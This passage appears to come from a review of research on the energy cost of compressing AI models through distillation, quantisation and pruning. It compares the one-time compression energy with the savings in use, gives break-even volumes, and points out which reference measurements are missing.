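Lambert and Luccioni's *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) reviewed 61 works on AI's environmental impact published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 36 covered inference and 31 covered training, but none treated adaptation after training (which includes fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation and pruning) as a separate stage. The review concludes that the energy developers use to make compressed models is "almost never reported" or weighed against later savings. Its search ended in autumn 2025, so it does not cover the distillation measurements of 2026.

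None of the pruning and quantisation studies above measured both the energy used for compression and the energy saved in use. Another study, *Less is More* (2024), gives a break-even volume of 108,617 answers for pruning a code model, based on counts of arithmetic operations. Pruning and fine-tuning took six hours, and the pruned model needed 20% fewer operations per answer. The calculation assumes that the GPU does only one answer's worth of arithmetic per second during those six hours. If the GPU could serve 30 answers a second in batches, the break-even volume would be about 3.3 million answers.

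| Method | One-time cost | Saving in use | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling translation models | Measured | Measured | Based on measurements of both |
| 4-bit quantisation, 7 to 8 billion weights | Runtime × rated power | Measured, on other machines | Calculated: 260,000 to 116 million tokens, or never |
| Pruning a code model | Runtime, converted to operations | Operations counted | Calculated: 108,617 answers |
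| Quantisation-aware training | Modelled for a research programme | Not measured against that cost | None |

Some studies measure a quantised model but not the unquantised reference. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) measured the energy used by a 4-bit model with 72 billion weights over 24 hours on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. The 16-bit weights alone would take about 144 GB, so the original could not run on that GPU. A fair reference would be the 16-bit model on at least four such GPUs. The saving relative to that system could be large, but the study did not measure it.
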